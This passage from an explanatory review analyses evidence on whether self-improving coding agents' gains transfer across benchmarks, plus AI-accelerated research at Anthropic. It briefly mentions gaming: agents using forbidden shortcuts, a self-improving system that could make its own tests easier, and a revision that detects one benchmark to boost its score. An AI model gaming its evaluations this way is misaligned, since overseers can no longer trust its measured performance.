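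transferred share = (24.5 − 20.0) / (50.0 − 20.0) = 4.5 / 30.0 = 15%

Zhang and colleagues take the two results as evidence of general skill. The 89% supports this well for coding. The three Polyglot percentages correspond to 32, 65 and 69 of the 225 exercises, and chance is very unlikely to explain a gain of 33. The 15% is much less certain because it is based on nine extra tasks out of 200. The 95% interval for that gain is about −4 to +13 points by the usual formula for two proportions.

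The comparison between benchmarks doesn't name the models, but the starting scores identify them. A first score of 14.2% on Polyglot matches o3-mini on the full set, and 20.0% on SWE-bench matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each agent therefore moved to a new benchmark and a new model at once. Tests that changed only the model suggest how much this matters:

| Run that produced the agent | Model used in the test | First agent | Best agent |
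|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (original) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

In this table, each agent is tested on the benchmark used in its own run. The agent from the SWE-bench run helped all three models. The agent from the Polyglot run helped o3-mini a lot, but with either Claude model it solved only about three more of the 225 exercises. Its small gain on SWE-bench may therefore be due as much to the switch to Claude as to the change of benchmark. Testing the Polyglot agent with o3-mini on SWE-bench would show which mattered more.

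The choice of tasks also affects the 15%. The search selected agents on the same SWE-bench tasks used to measure the 30-point gain from direct evolution, which tends to inflate that gain. On Polyglot, the gain was 24 points on the tasks that guided the search and 16.5 on the full set. If the SWE-bench gain shrank by the same proportion, the transferred share would rise from 15% to about 22%.

The SWE-bench sample was also narrow, since 153 of its 200 tasks came from Django and the rest from two other Python projects. The resulting agent still did well on short exercises in C++, Rust and Java, so its new tools were not specific to Django. SWE-bench tasks involve searching large projects and sometimes changing several files, while most Polyglot tasks involve writing one file. An agent that can handle the larger tasks may need little more to handle the smaller ones, which would explain why transfer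 was stronger from SWE-bench to Polyglot than the reverse.

Gains also carried over between programming languages. In another run, Zhang and colleagues evolved an agent only on Polyglot's Python exercises. It did slightly better in Python than the agent evolved on all the languages, and worse in the others. But in those other languages it still clearly beat both the initial agent and Aider.

### Hyperagents: an improvement procedure that can change

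Outside programming, a system that scores better isn't necessarily better at improving itself. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) address this by letting the system change its own improvement procedure. They first released the paper in March 2026 and revised it in November.

A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent solves problems, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including the meta agent itself. The first meta agent's only instruction is to modify any part of the code, and it can look through earlier agents and their results. Hyperagents have no fixed diagnosis step like the one o1 performs in the DGM. In the main experiments, the rules for choosing parents and scoring agents stay fixed.

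On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the DGM, from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full set. The researchers also evolved agents on paper review and robotics at the same time. In paper review, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robotics, it writes the reward formula used to train a simulated four-legged robot by reinforcement learning. The task during the search was to make the robot walk forward, and the final test was to make it raise its body as high as possible.

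The table gives the median of five runs, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| System | Paper review | Robotics score |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 71.0% (59.0–75.0) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0% (0–13.0) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Original DGM | 0% (0–51.0) | 0 (0–0.090) |
| DGM adapted to each field by people | 59.0% (57.0–65.0) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

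The rise from 0% to 71% in paper review overstates how much the agent's judgement improved. The first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and random accept-or-reject answers in the right format would score about 50%. Against the adapted DGM, which is a more informative comparison, Hyperagents had higher medians in both fields, but neither difference was statistically significant. The system therefore seems to work without the human adaptation that the DGM needed, but it hasn't clearly outperformed the adapted version.

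The robotics test shows broader transfer than a new set of similar exercises would. A reward for walking does not make a robot jump, yet hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that led to jumping. The adapted DGM often wrote rewards that only made the robot stand tall.

### Moving an improvement procedure to a new field

The most direct test of whether self-improvement transfers used a third field, grading solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Zhang and colleagues took a hyperagent from each of five earlier runs on paper review and robotics, froze its meta agent, and gave that meta agent 50 rounds to produce better maths graders. Their measure, imp@50, is the best new grader's test score minus the starting agent's score.

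They repeated this with several controls. Some began with the untrained first agent, and others transferred only half of the hyperagent:

| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points | 0 to 13.0 |
| Task agent only | 10.0 points | 0 to 56.0 |
| Meta agent only | 62.0 points | 55.0 to 66.0 |
| Task agent and meta agent | 63.0 points | 54.0 to 63.0 |
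| Agent from the adapted DGM | 0 points | 0 to 1.0 |

The transferred hyperagents initially scored zero on maths grading, so they started with no ready-made grader. Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, the part that makes improvements. This is the best evidence from these systems that an improvement procedure can be useful outside the field where it developed.

This may be because its new features included record-keeping, which is as useful for grading maths as for reviewing papers. One meta agent had written a program that recorded every generation's score and calculated whether recent changes were helping. It also kept notes between rounds. In one note, it wrote that generation 55 had the best accuracy on paper review but rejected too many papers, while generation 64 was better balanced, and it proposed combining their strengths.

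The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The first maths grader also scored zero because of its output format, so part of the 63-point gain comes from learning to give answers the scoring program could read. Starting every system with a correctly formatted grader would separate this from better grading. Each condition also had only five runs. The hand-built ProofAutoGrader scored 67.0% on the same test, and if it is a fair guide, the final scores show that the transferred system learned more than a format.

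A longer experiment tested whether the advantage keeps growing. This time the meta agent could keep changing, and each system had 200 rounds. Systems that began with a transferred hyperagent reached 64.0% (interval 55.0 to 72.0), and those that began from scratch reached 61.0% (51.0 to 68.0). The difference is not statistically significant. The transferred hyperagent gave a large advantage at 50 rounds, but systems that began from scratch had almost caught up by 200.

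The scores could understate the advantage, since gains become harder near the scores of the best known graders. Still, Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. Independent researchers have since tested Hyperagents and the choice of parents in an audit of sixteen self-improved agents.

### Two later systems: the Mendel Gödel Machine and DarwinX

Two systems from August 2026 further test transfer between coding benchmarks. The first, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), changes the evidence an agent sees before it edits itself. The DGM shows the agent one failed task at a time. The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) can also show it two of its own attempts at different tasks, which helps to separate a recurring weakness from a one-off failure. It can also compare the agent's failed attempt with another agent's attempt at the same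 task.

Liu and colleagues compared MGM with an earlier system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which picks parents by how well their descendants perform. Both used the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and the same number of evaluations. On a 60-task sample of Polyglot, HGM raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9%, while MGM raised it to 93.2%. The researchers then froze both agents and tested them on samples of two other benchmarks.

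DarwinX (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is a project by Salesforce researchers, separate from Jenny Zhang's. It evolves scaffolds under a stricter rule. A child must improve overall and may lose only a little on tasks its parent solved. The system can also merge agents that are good at different tasks. The researchers evolved a scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and ran it unchanged on SWE-bench Verified.

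| System | Evolved on | Tested on | Comparison | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| DGM | Polyglot | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| HGM | Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| HGM | Polyglot | SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% |
| MGM | Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| MGM | Polyglot | SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 55.0% |
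| DarwinX | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 84.2% |

HGM's result is the clearest case of a narrow gain. Its agent improved by 27 points on Polyglot but slightly worsened, on average, on the other two benchmarks. MGM's agent did improve on two new benchmarks, and MGM's way of comparing attempts may have led to more general changes. But the agent solved only six and eight more tasks out of 60, and each gain alone could be due to chance. No agent was evolved directly on those two benchmarks, so the share of the gain from direct evolution that transferred can't be calculated either.

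MGM's improvements also transferred to another model. An agent it evolved on SWE-bench Verified with Qwen raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on the same 60 tasks from 45.0% to 75.0%. HGM's agent raised it to 70.0%, so both systems' agents transferred well between models, although only MGM's transferred well between benchmarks. Transfer between models shows that a scaffold does not depend on one model's particular behavior, but it does not show whether the scaffold would help with a new kind of task.

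The DarwinX comparison is weaker than it looks in the table. The 80.8% score comes from a hand-built scaffold other than the one DarwinX started from, so the 3.4-point difference does not measure how much evolution added. Zhang and colleagues at Salesforce tested only this direction. Their feedback during a SWE-bench run would have rewarded finishing an attempt, whether or not it fixed the problem.

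DarwinX provides better evidence about whether gains extend to new tasks of the same kind. On TerminalWorld, another set of command-line tasks, its score on the training tasks rose from 50.5% to 100%. On 41 held-out tasks, the same search raised the score only from 61.0% to 68.3%, a gain of three tasks. The training figure comes from a changing sample, so the two gains are not exactly comparable, but most of the apparent improvement did not carry over to the held-out tasks.

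Transfer was much better in web browsing. DarwinX evolved a scaffold on 300 invented requests, with an AI judge scoring the attempts, and then attempted 1,260 automatically checked benchmark tasks. Its score rose from 43.5% to 93.0%, with answers obtained by forbidden shortcuts counted as failures. The new skills were instructions to work out what a correct result would look like and check for it before finishing. The scaffold from Terminal-Bench had gained similar skills. Such checks help in many tasks, as they did in the experiments where long reasoning about maths improved programming.

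### A varied archive with a fixed objective

The DGM's archive helps because useful changes do not always raise an agent's score immediately. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench scaffold, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only the current best agent would have discarded them. Zhang and colleagues call the archive's approach open-ended exploration, since any working agent might later lead to a better one.

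The DGM is less open-ended than the term usually implies. Edward Hughes and colleagues define an open-ended system as one that keeps producing things an observer finds new and can learn from. The DGM produces new agents, but people choose the benchmark used to judge them. An agent that gained an ability the benchmark did not test would be no more likely to become a parent.

Saturating the benchmark would also disrupt the search. The DGM does not let an agent with a perfect score become a parent, because that agent has no failures to learn from. Someone would have to supply a harder benchmark for the search to continue.

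Zhang and colleagues suggest evolving the tasks along with the agents, as does *Hyperagents*. As agents improved, the system would produce new tasks at the edge of their ability. An earlier system, POET, did this with simulated environments, making them more complex as it solved them. This is harder for general AI work, because a useful task must be worth learning and have a reliable check. METR found that models have so far been poor at designing evaluations. A system that controlled its own tests could also raise its scores by making the tests easier, and Hyperagents keeps its evaluation fixed partly for safety.

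A benchmark ladder substitutes for such a system, with people generating the tasks. It keeps changing the goal and gives agents a chance to reuse what they have learned. The DGM's 89% shows that they can reuse a lot when the next benchmark needs similar tools. HGM's agent would have started its next benchmark with almost no advantage.

For gains to compound across benchmarks, an agent that has climbed several must also improve faster on the next one than a fresh agent does. The maths-grading experiment tested this on a small scale, with paper review and robotics as the first step and maths grading as the second. The experienced agent improved faster at first but had no clear lead over the fresh one after 200 rounds. Two steps are too few to tell whether the advantage would grow with a third or fourth.

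Even if gains on successive benchmarks did compound, they would depend on what people thought to measure. The benchmarks here reward finished code, correct grades and completed web tasks, all of which a program can score against a known answer. None of them rewards an agent for finding a problem worth solving, so these searches don't directly select for that skill. People could add a benchmark for it only if they found a way to score it.

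## An audit of sixteen self-improved agents

An agent's benchmark score is an average over many tasks, so it can rise even if the agent now fails at tasks it used to solve. The score also leaves out what the agent costs to run and how it performs on other benchmarks. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined all three for sixteen self-improved agents. They applied four improvement methods to two scaffolds on two benchmarks, with one run for each combination. Every agent used GPT-5.4 with fixed weights, so any improvement came from changes to the scaffold.

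### The methods, scaffolds and benchmarks

The four methods differ in how they find and keep changes:

- Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE) has a debugging agent write a report on each task, then revises the newest version of the scaffold.
- Hyperagents can also rewrite its own improvement procedure.
- A-Evolve has a model judge the agent's behaviour without seeing its scores, and keeps a revision only if the score then rises.
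- GEPA revises the scaffold after reflecting on example runs, and builds on agents that have the best score on at least one task.

The methods could edit all the source code of one scaffold, MiniSWE. In OpenAI's Codex, they could change only the outer layer, such as prompts, written skills and settings. τ³-Banking has 97 customer-service tasks and Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 command-line tasks. The methods used fifty tasks from each benchmark to guide revisions, and some used about twenty more to choose among those revisions. The rest were held out.

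### Reliability and coverage

Each agent attempted every task eight times. Reliability is the share of all attempts that succeed, and coverage is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once. They can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example:

| | Successes before (out of 8) | Successes after (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Task 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Task 3 | 2 | 0 |
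| Task 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Reliability | 8/32 = 25% | 16/32 = 50% |
| Coverage | 3/4 = 75% | 2/4 = 50% |

This agent became twice as reliable, but it gained one task and lost two. The table below gives the real changes from the starting agent, in percentage points:

| Benchmark and scaffold | Method | Reliability | Coverage | Tasks gained | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-Banking, MiniSWE | AHE | +5.4 | +11.3 | 15 | 4 |
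| | Hyperagents | +5.2 | +3.1 | 13 | 10 |
| | A-Evolve | −1.2 | +1.0 | 7 | 6 |
| | GEPA | +0.8 | +4.1 | 10 | 6 |
| τ³-Banking, Codex | AHE | +5.9 | +6.2 | 12 | 6 |
| | Hyperagents | +6.6 | +9.3 | 11 | 2 |
| | A-Evolve | −2.2 | +1.0 | 9 | 8 |
| | GEPA | −0.8 | −3.1 | 6 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, MiniSWE | AHE | +4.4 | +1.1 | 4 | 3 |
| | Hyperagents | +1.8 | −1.1 | 3 | 4 |
| | A-Evolve | +2.1 | 0.0 | 2 | 2 |
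| | GEPA | +2.7 | +2.2 | 4 | 2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Codex | AHE | +2.1 | +1.1 | 5 | 4 |
| | Hyperagents | +2.7 | −3.4 | 2 | 5 |
| | A-Evolve | −2.0 | −2.2 | 1 | 3 |
| | GEPA | −1.8 | −3.4 | 2 | 5 |

Reliability rose for eleven agents and coverage for ten. All sixteen gained some tasks and lost others, with 106 gains and 79 losses in total.

Some of these changes reflect clear differences in behaviour. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must repair a database from a damaged log. The starting agent destroyed the log while inspecting it and never succeeded, while an agent evolved with GEPA copied the log first and succeeded seven times out of eight. In another task, the agent must write a program that draws an image. One evolved agent learned to submit a self-contained program, and its successes rose from two to six. Another began submitting a program that relied on a file missing from the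 test environment, and its successes fell from six to one.

### How much is noise

Many of the tasks could have been gained or lost by chance. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If the same unchanged agent made two sets of eight attempts, it would have a 49% chance of solving the task in one set but not the other. Repeating the eight attempts with the starting agent would show how many tasks are gained or lost without any evolution.

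Average scores also vary from one pass through the benchmark to the next, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 4.8 points. AHE's agent on Terminal-Bench 2 and MiniSWE scored 18 points higher than the starting agent on the first pass, but only 4.4 points higher over all eight passes. GEPA's agent on τ³-Banking and Codex was 8.3 points ahead on the first pass and 0.8 points behind over all eight. A rough calculation from these standard deviations suggests that five of the eleven reliability gains are too large for chance to explain easily. All five came from AHE or Hyperagents, and four were on τ³-Banking. One run for each combination is also too few to rank the methods.

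### What the improved agents cost

Of the eleven agents with better reliability, eight cost more per attempt than the agents they started from. A more expensive agent can still save money if it needs fewer attempts. On τ³-Banking with MiniSWE, AHE's agent cost $0.89 per attempt and covered 56.7% of the tasks in four attempts. The starting agent cost $0.78 per attempt and covered 54.6% in eight. AHE's agent reached slightly higher coverage for about $3.56 per task, compared with $6.23 for the starting agent.

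Evolution cost between $723 and $2,373 per run. On Terminal-Bench 2 with MiniSWE, AHE made the agent more reliable and about $0.135 cheaper per attempt. At that rate, recovering the $853 spent on evolution would take about 6,300 attempts, not counting the value of the extra successes.

### Transfer to held-out tasks and other benchmarks

Reliability on the held-out tasks of the same benchmark improved for ten of the sixteen agents, including seven of the eight evolved with AHE or Hyperagents. Wang and colleagues report how much the held-out tasks and the tasks that guided the revisions each contributed to the overall change. Dividing each contribution by the number of tasks in its group makes the gains comparable. On τ³-Banking, the eight agents improved by an average of about 2.6 points on the tasks that guided the revisions and 1.1 points on the held-out ones. On Terminal-Bench 2, the averages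 were about 2.9 and 2.1 points. Roughly half the gain or more carried over to new tasks of the same kind, though the averages are small.

The researchers then tested the agents, without further changes, on outside benchmarks. They ran the τ³-Banking agents on τ²-bench, which has 278 customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms, and the Terminal-Bench agents on DeepSWE, which has 113 long programming tasks.

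| Outside benchmark | Agents with higher coverage | Change in coverage | Agents with higher reliability | Change in reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 1 of 8 | −1.0 to +1.5 | 5 of 8 | −2.0 to +2.7 |
| DeepSWE | 7 of 8 | −2.7 to +8.0 | 2 of 8 | −2.3 to +3.1 |

The loss of coverage on τ²-bench is weak evidence of harm, because the starting agents already covered more than 96% of its tasks and had little room to improve. DeepSWE left more room, and AHE's agent on Codex raised coverage there from 77.0% to 85.0%, but its reliability barely changed, going from 45.1% to 45.0%. It solved more of the tasks at least once without succeeding more often overall. This would help someone who can run an agent eight times and recognise a correct result, but not someone who needs the first attempt to work.

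The code partly explains the weak transfer. One change Hyperagents made to MiniSWE detects τ³-Banking tasks and gives the model structured tools for that benchmark instead of the command line. Adding only this change to the starting agent raised reliability from 27.4% to 34.4%, while the complete set of revisions raised it to 32.6%. The change doesn't help on tasks where those tools don't exist.

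The same example shows that the gains from useful changes do not always add up. New written guidance, the other main part of the revision, raised reliability by 4.6 points by itself. The two parts would have added 11.6 points together if their effects were independent, but they added only 5.2. The estimated shortfall is 6.3 points (95% interval 1.2 to 11.7). AHE's changes on the same benchmark showed no clear interference, so combining revisions can reduce their gains but does not always do so.

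### Whether a high score marks a good parent

A search can start its next round from any earlier agent, and most methods favour agents with high scores. Zhang and colleagues justified this for the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) by assuming that better coders are also better at improving themselves. The audit tested how well scores identify agents with room to improve. For each benchmark and scaffold, the researchers used A-Evolve's procedure to produce three children from each of the four evolved agents. The best parent was the one whose children improved most, on average, over its own reliability on held-out tasks.

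They then calculated how often the selection rules of Hyperagents, A-Evolve and GEPA would have picked that parent. A random choice would pick it 25% of the time.

| Benchmark and scaffold | Rules pick the best parent | Average change from the best parent |
|---|---|---|
| τ³-Banking, MiniSWE | 17.5% | −2.0 points |
| τ³-Banking, Codex | 8.8% | +19.6 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2, MiniSWE | 59.5% | +4.0 points |
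| Terminal-Bench 2, Codex | 55.7% | +1.5 points |

The rules did worse than chance on general tasks and much better than chance on coding tasks. This fits the idea that coding scores are a better guide when the improvement work is itself coding. But there were only four groups of parents, so the difference between the two benchmarks could easily be luck.

In every group, a parent other than the highest-scoring one improved most. The measure makes this likely because it subtracts the parent's score. A parent that scored high partly by luck will seem to improve less, and a strong parent has less room to improve. A search for the best final agent should favor parents whose children perform well, even if those children gain little over their parent.

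Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, had examined the same assumption on coding benchmarks alone. They measured an agent's potential by the best performance in its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. The DGM and another system, SICA, choose parents using score-based measures, which correlated with this potential at only 0.27 to 0.44.

Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), estimates potential by adding up test results across the clade:

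estimated potential = tests passed in the clade ÷ tests attempted in the clade

Suppose agent A passes 4 of 10 tests, and its two children pass 6 of 10 and 14 of 20. Combining these results gives A an estimate of 24/40, or 60%. Agent B passes 5 of 10, but its only child passes 4 of 20, so B's estimate is 9/30, or 30%. The DGM's formula would give B's higher score more weight, while HGM usually builds on A. HGM's choice is partly random, which gives agents with few results a chance.

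HGM's estimates correlated with potential at 0.63 and 0.78 on the two benchmarks. They use more evidence than a single agent's score, including how that agent's descendants have performed so far. HGM also found a better agent for SWE-bench Verified, which scored 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for the DGM's and 50.0% for SICA's, though repeated errors stopped SICA's search after 45% of its budget. Both studies suggest that a benchmark score is a weak guide to further improvement, although for coding it is better than no guide.

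Even a good way of choosing parents does not guarantee broad skill. An HGM agent evolved on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5-mini transferred to a new model and very similar tasks: run with GPT-5 on SWE-bench Lite, it matched the best officially checked human-built agents. But in the later comparison with the Mendel Gödel Machine, an HGM agent evolved on Polyglot gained almost nothing on two other software benchmarks.

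### Overfitting and held-out selection

A search that tries many revisions and keeps the highest scorer will partly select for luck and for tricks that work only on the tasks used for scoring. Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026) measured this in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, using a small model on ALFWorld, a benchmark of text-based household tasks. Their system, RSEA, repeatedly rewrites a short set of strategies, skills and procedures in the model's prompt. In the normal version, a rewrite replaces the best one so far only if it scores higher on a separate set of tasks.

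| Version | Score on the selection tasks | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Agent before evolution | – | 63.6% |
| Selection on the same tasks used for rewriting | 100% | 66.7% |
| Selection on held-out tasks | – | 67.3% |

Without held-out tasks, the development score rose to 100%, but the test score was only 3.1 points above the original agent's, so the development score greatly overstated the improvement. Using separate selection tasks raised the test score by just 0.6 points, so in this experiment they did more to make the score accurate than to improve the agent. The 100% is also less impressive because the development set had only 30 tasks.

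Testing rewrites on held-out tasks mattered more where rewriting made the agent worse. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, every rewrite scored worse on the held-out tasks, so RSEA kept the original agent. Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method that updates its notes without such a check, did well on ALFWorld but scored 0.136 on WebShop, compared with 0.429 for an ordinary agent. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the missing check may not explain the whole difference.

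A strict check can also discard good agents. The researchers replayed past decisions under a rule that accepted a revision only if it raised the average score and lost little on individual tasks. The methods' original rules had kept the best available agent in fifteen of sixteen cases, but the stricter rule kept it in only six. Each agent's scores came from two attempts at about twenty tasks, so noise probably caused some of the rejections.

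### Whether there was anything general to learn

*EvoAgentBench* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared records of agents' work on web research, programming problems, software repair and office tasks to identify reusable procedures, such as ways of searching or debugging. It then selected 528 training tasks and 267 test tasks so that every test task shares at least one procedure with a related training task. Poor transfer therefore cannot mean that the training tasks contained nothing useful for the test tasks.

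When the researchers supplied their own descriptions of these procedures, agents improved on new tasks in all four fields. Three automatic methods, including GEPA, had to learn from the training tasks alone. None improved results in every combination of model, scaffold and field, and some lessons made agents worse. The researchers' descriptions had an advantage, because their extraction process had access to the correct answers to the source tasks and the researchers controlled which procedures an agent received. The result still shows that general lessons were available and that current methods often failed to find them or use them at the right time.

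### Evolution against extra attempts

Evolving a scaffold involves running an agent on the same tasks many times, and repeated attempts alone can raise a score. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from that of evolution by giving each approach five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They evolved the scaffolds with AHE and averaged the results over three models.

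| Approach | Without test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, starting scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One scaffold evolved for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Scaffold revised separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

In the first column, the model chose its final answer or submitted the latest one. In the second, it saw the benchmark's test results, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed. Evolving one scaffold was the worst use of the extra computation in both columns. After evolution with test results, a single attempt succeeded 69.7% of the time on average, so most of the rise to 79.0% came from allowing several attempts.

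An evolved scaffold could still be worth more in the long run if it helped on new tasks, because developers pay for the evolution once, while five attempts cost five times as much on every new task. But when the researchers evolved scaffolds on 45 tasks, used another 10 to choose among them and tested them on the remaining 34, the average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution.

AHE did better in the sixteen-agent audit than in the other study. Its agent on MiniSWE improved by about 8 points on Terminal-Bench 2's held-out tasks. That run had twenty rounds of evolution, compared with five in the other study, but doubling the number to ten there did not help Claude Opus 4.6. The audit's figure comes from one run and only 20 held-out tasks, so it does not establish that longer evolution solves the problem.

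Revising a scaffold worked much better on unfamiliar games. Wang, Zhu and colleagues started from VISTA, a strong visual scaffold, and gave the agent up to 2,000 actions in each of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. With a fixed scaffold, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3%. It scored 59.3% when it could keep notes and 77.5% when it could also write new tools and skills. Under the same three conditions, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1%, 25.9% and 38.2%.

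In one game that depends on matching symbols, Terra misread the shapes and completed one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could write its own tools, it wrote a program to compare the symbols cell by cell, and it finished the game in 256 actions. Writing tools may help less on Terminal-Bench, since a command line is enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve.

The game results are good evidence that a model can improve its own scaffold when it faces a new problem and gets detailed feedback. They do not show whether the improvements transfer between games, because the agent revised its scaffold separately for each one. Researchers could test whether the improvements accumulate by comparing an agent that carries its tools from one game to the next with one that starts afresh each time.

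## AI research inside the laboratories: do gains compound?

Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds have shown only small and uneven signs of getting better at improving themselves. AI companies run a much larger version of this process by using their current models to help build the next ones. If each model speeds up research enough, the gains could compound. Much of the evidence comes from companies measuring their own staff, though outside researchers have begun to check it.

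### A 52-fold speed-up on one task

Anthropic gives each model it releases the same code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

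Anthropic warns against reading these self-reported figures as speed-ups of real training. The measured speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and code that engineers have already optimised can be improved much less.

Even a real 52-fold speed-up on one task would do little for research as a whole if the task takes up little of the time. Engineers call this Amdahl's law:

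total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of research time that the task takes and s is the speed-up on that task. If the task takes 10 hours out of every 100, a 52-fold speed-up cuts those 10 hours to 0.2. The other 90 hours don't change, so the research takes 90.2 hours in total and is only 1.11 times as fast.

| Share of research time | Total speed-up if the task is 3 times as fast | 52 times as fast | Instant |
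|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 2.50 | 8.5 | 10.0 |

With a 10% share, the whole rise from 3-fold to 52-fold makes research less than 4% faster. The formula assumes researchers keep doing the same mix of work, so it misses any benefit from doing far more optimisation once it takes almost no time. But Anthropic has already run into the limit the formula describes, because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

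### How much of the work Claude does

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, covers many more kinds of work. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says Claude "leads" the work at this level.

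Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at a level where AI collaborated or led, and none was at AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the March figure at 1%, so nearly all the increase came in about five months.

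Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. Outsiders can't check the records or the ratings. If the models consistently overrated Claude's role, the 26% would be too high, but a constant bias would not explain such a steep rise.

Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, not how fast models improve as a result. Anthropic's staff also give Claude work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of software error, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Such work can raise Claude's share without speeding up the development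 of the next model.

Measures of output have similar weaknesses. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

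Anthropic used an earlier staff survey in a February risk report. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions, and people's difficulty in estimating how much AI helps them. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

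### Whether models now improve faster

The pace at which new models improve is a better test than the amount of code, because it reflects every bottleneck in the process. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of that pace due to AI.

In an outside assessment published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Between August and October, METR had interviewed staff and examined Anthropic's training information, computing capacity and scores for unreleased models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that, on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one,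 with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range was 1.3 to 3.

METR found that growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research. The pace had risen by 90%, and 80% of that is 72%, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is less than a doubling, so METR's central estimate is compatible with what Anthropic reported in September.

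The estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and models may have improved more on these than on other tasks. METR also notes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than usual. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

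Some employees estimated in informal Slack polls in October that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, a 12-fold speed-up on 45% of the work would make the whole job about 1.7 times as fast, so the estimate could be accurate for part of it. Staff may also overestimate the help they get, as developers did in METR's 2025 trial.

METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants and that fully autonomous contributions have mattered little so far. It saw signs that this could soon change.

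### Research without a fixed score

Models make the largest gains where someone has already defined the goal. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power.

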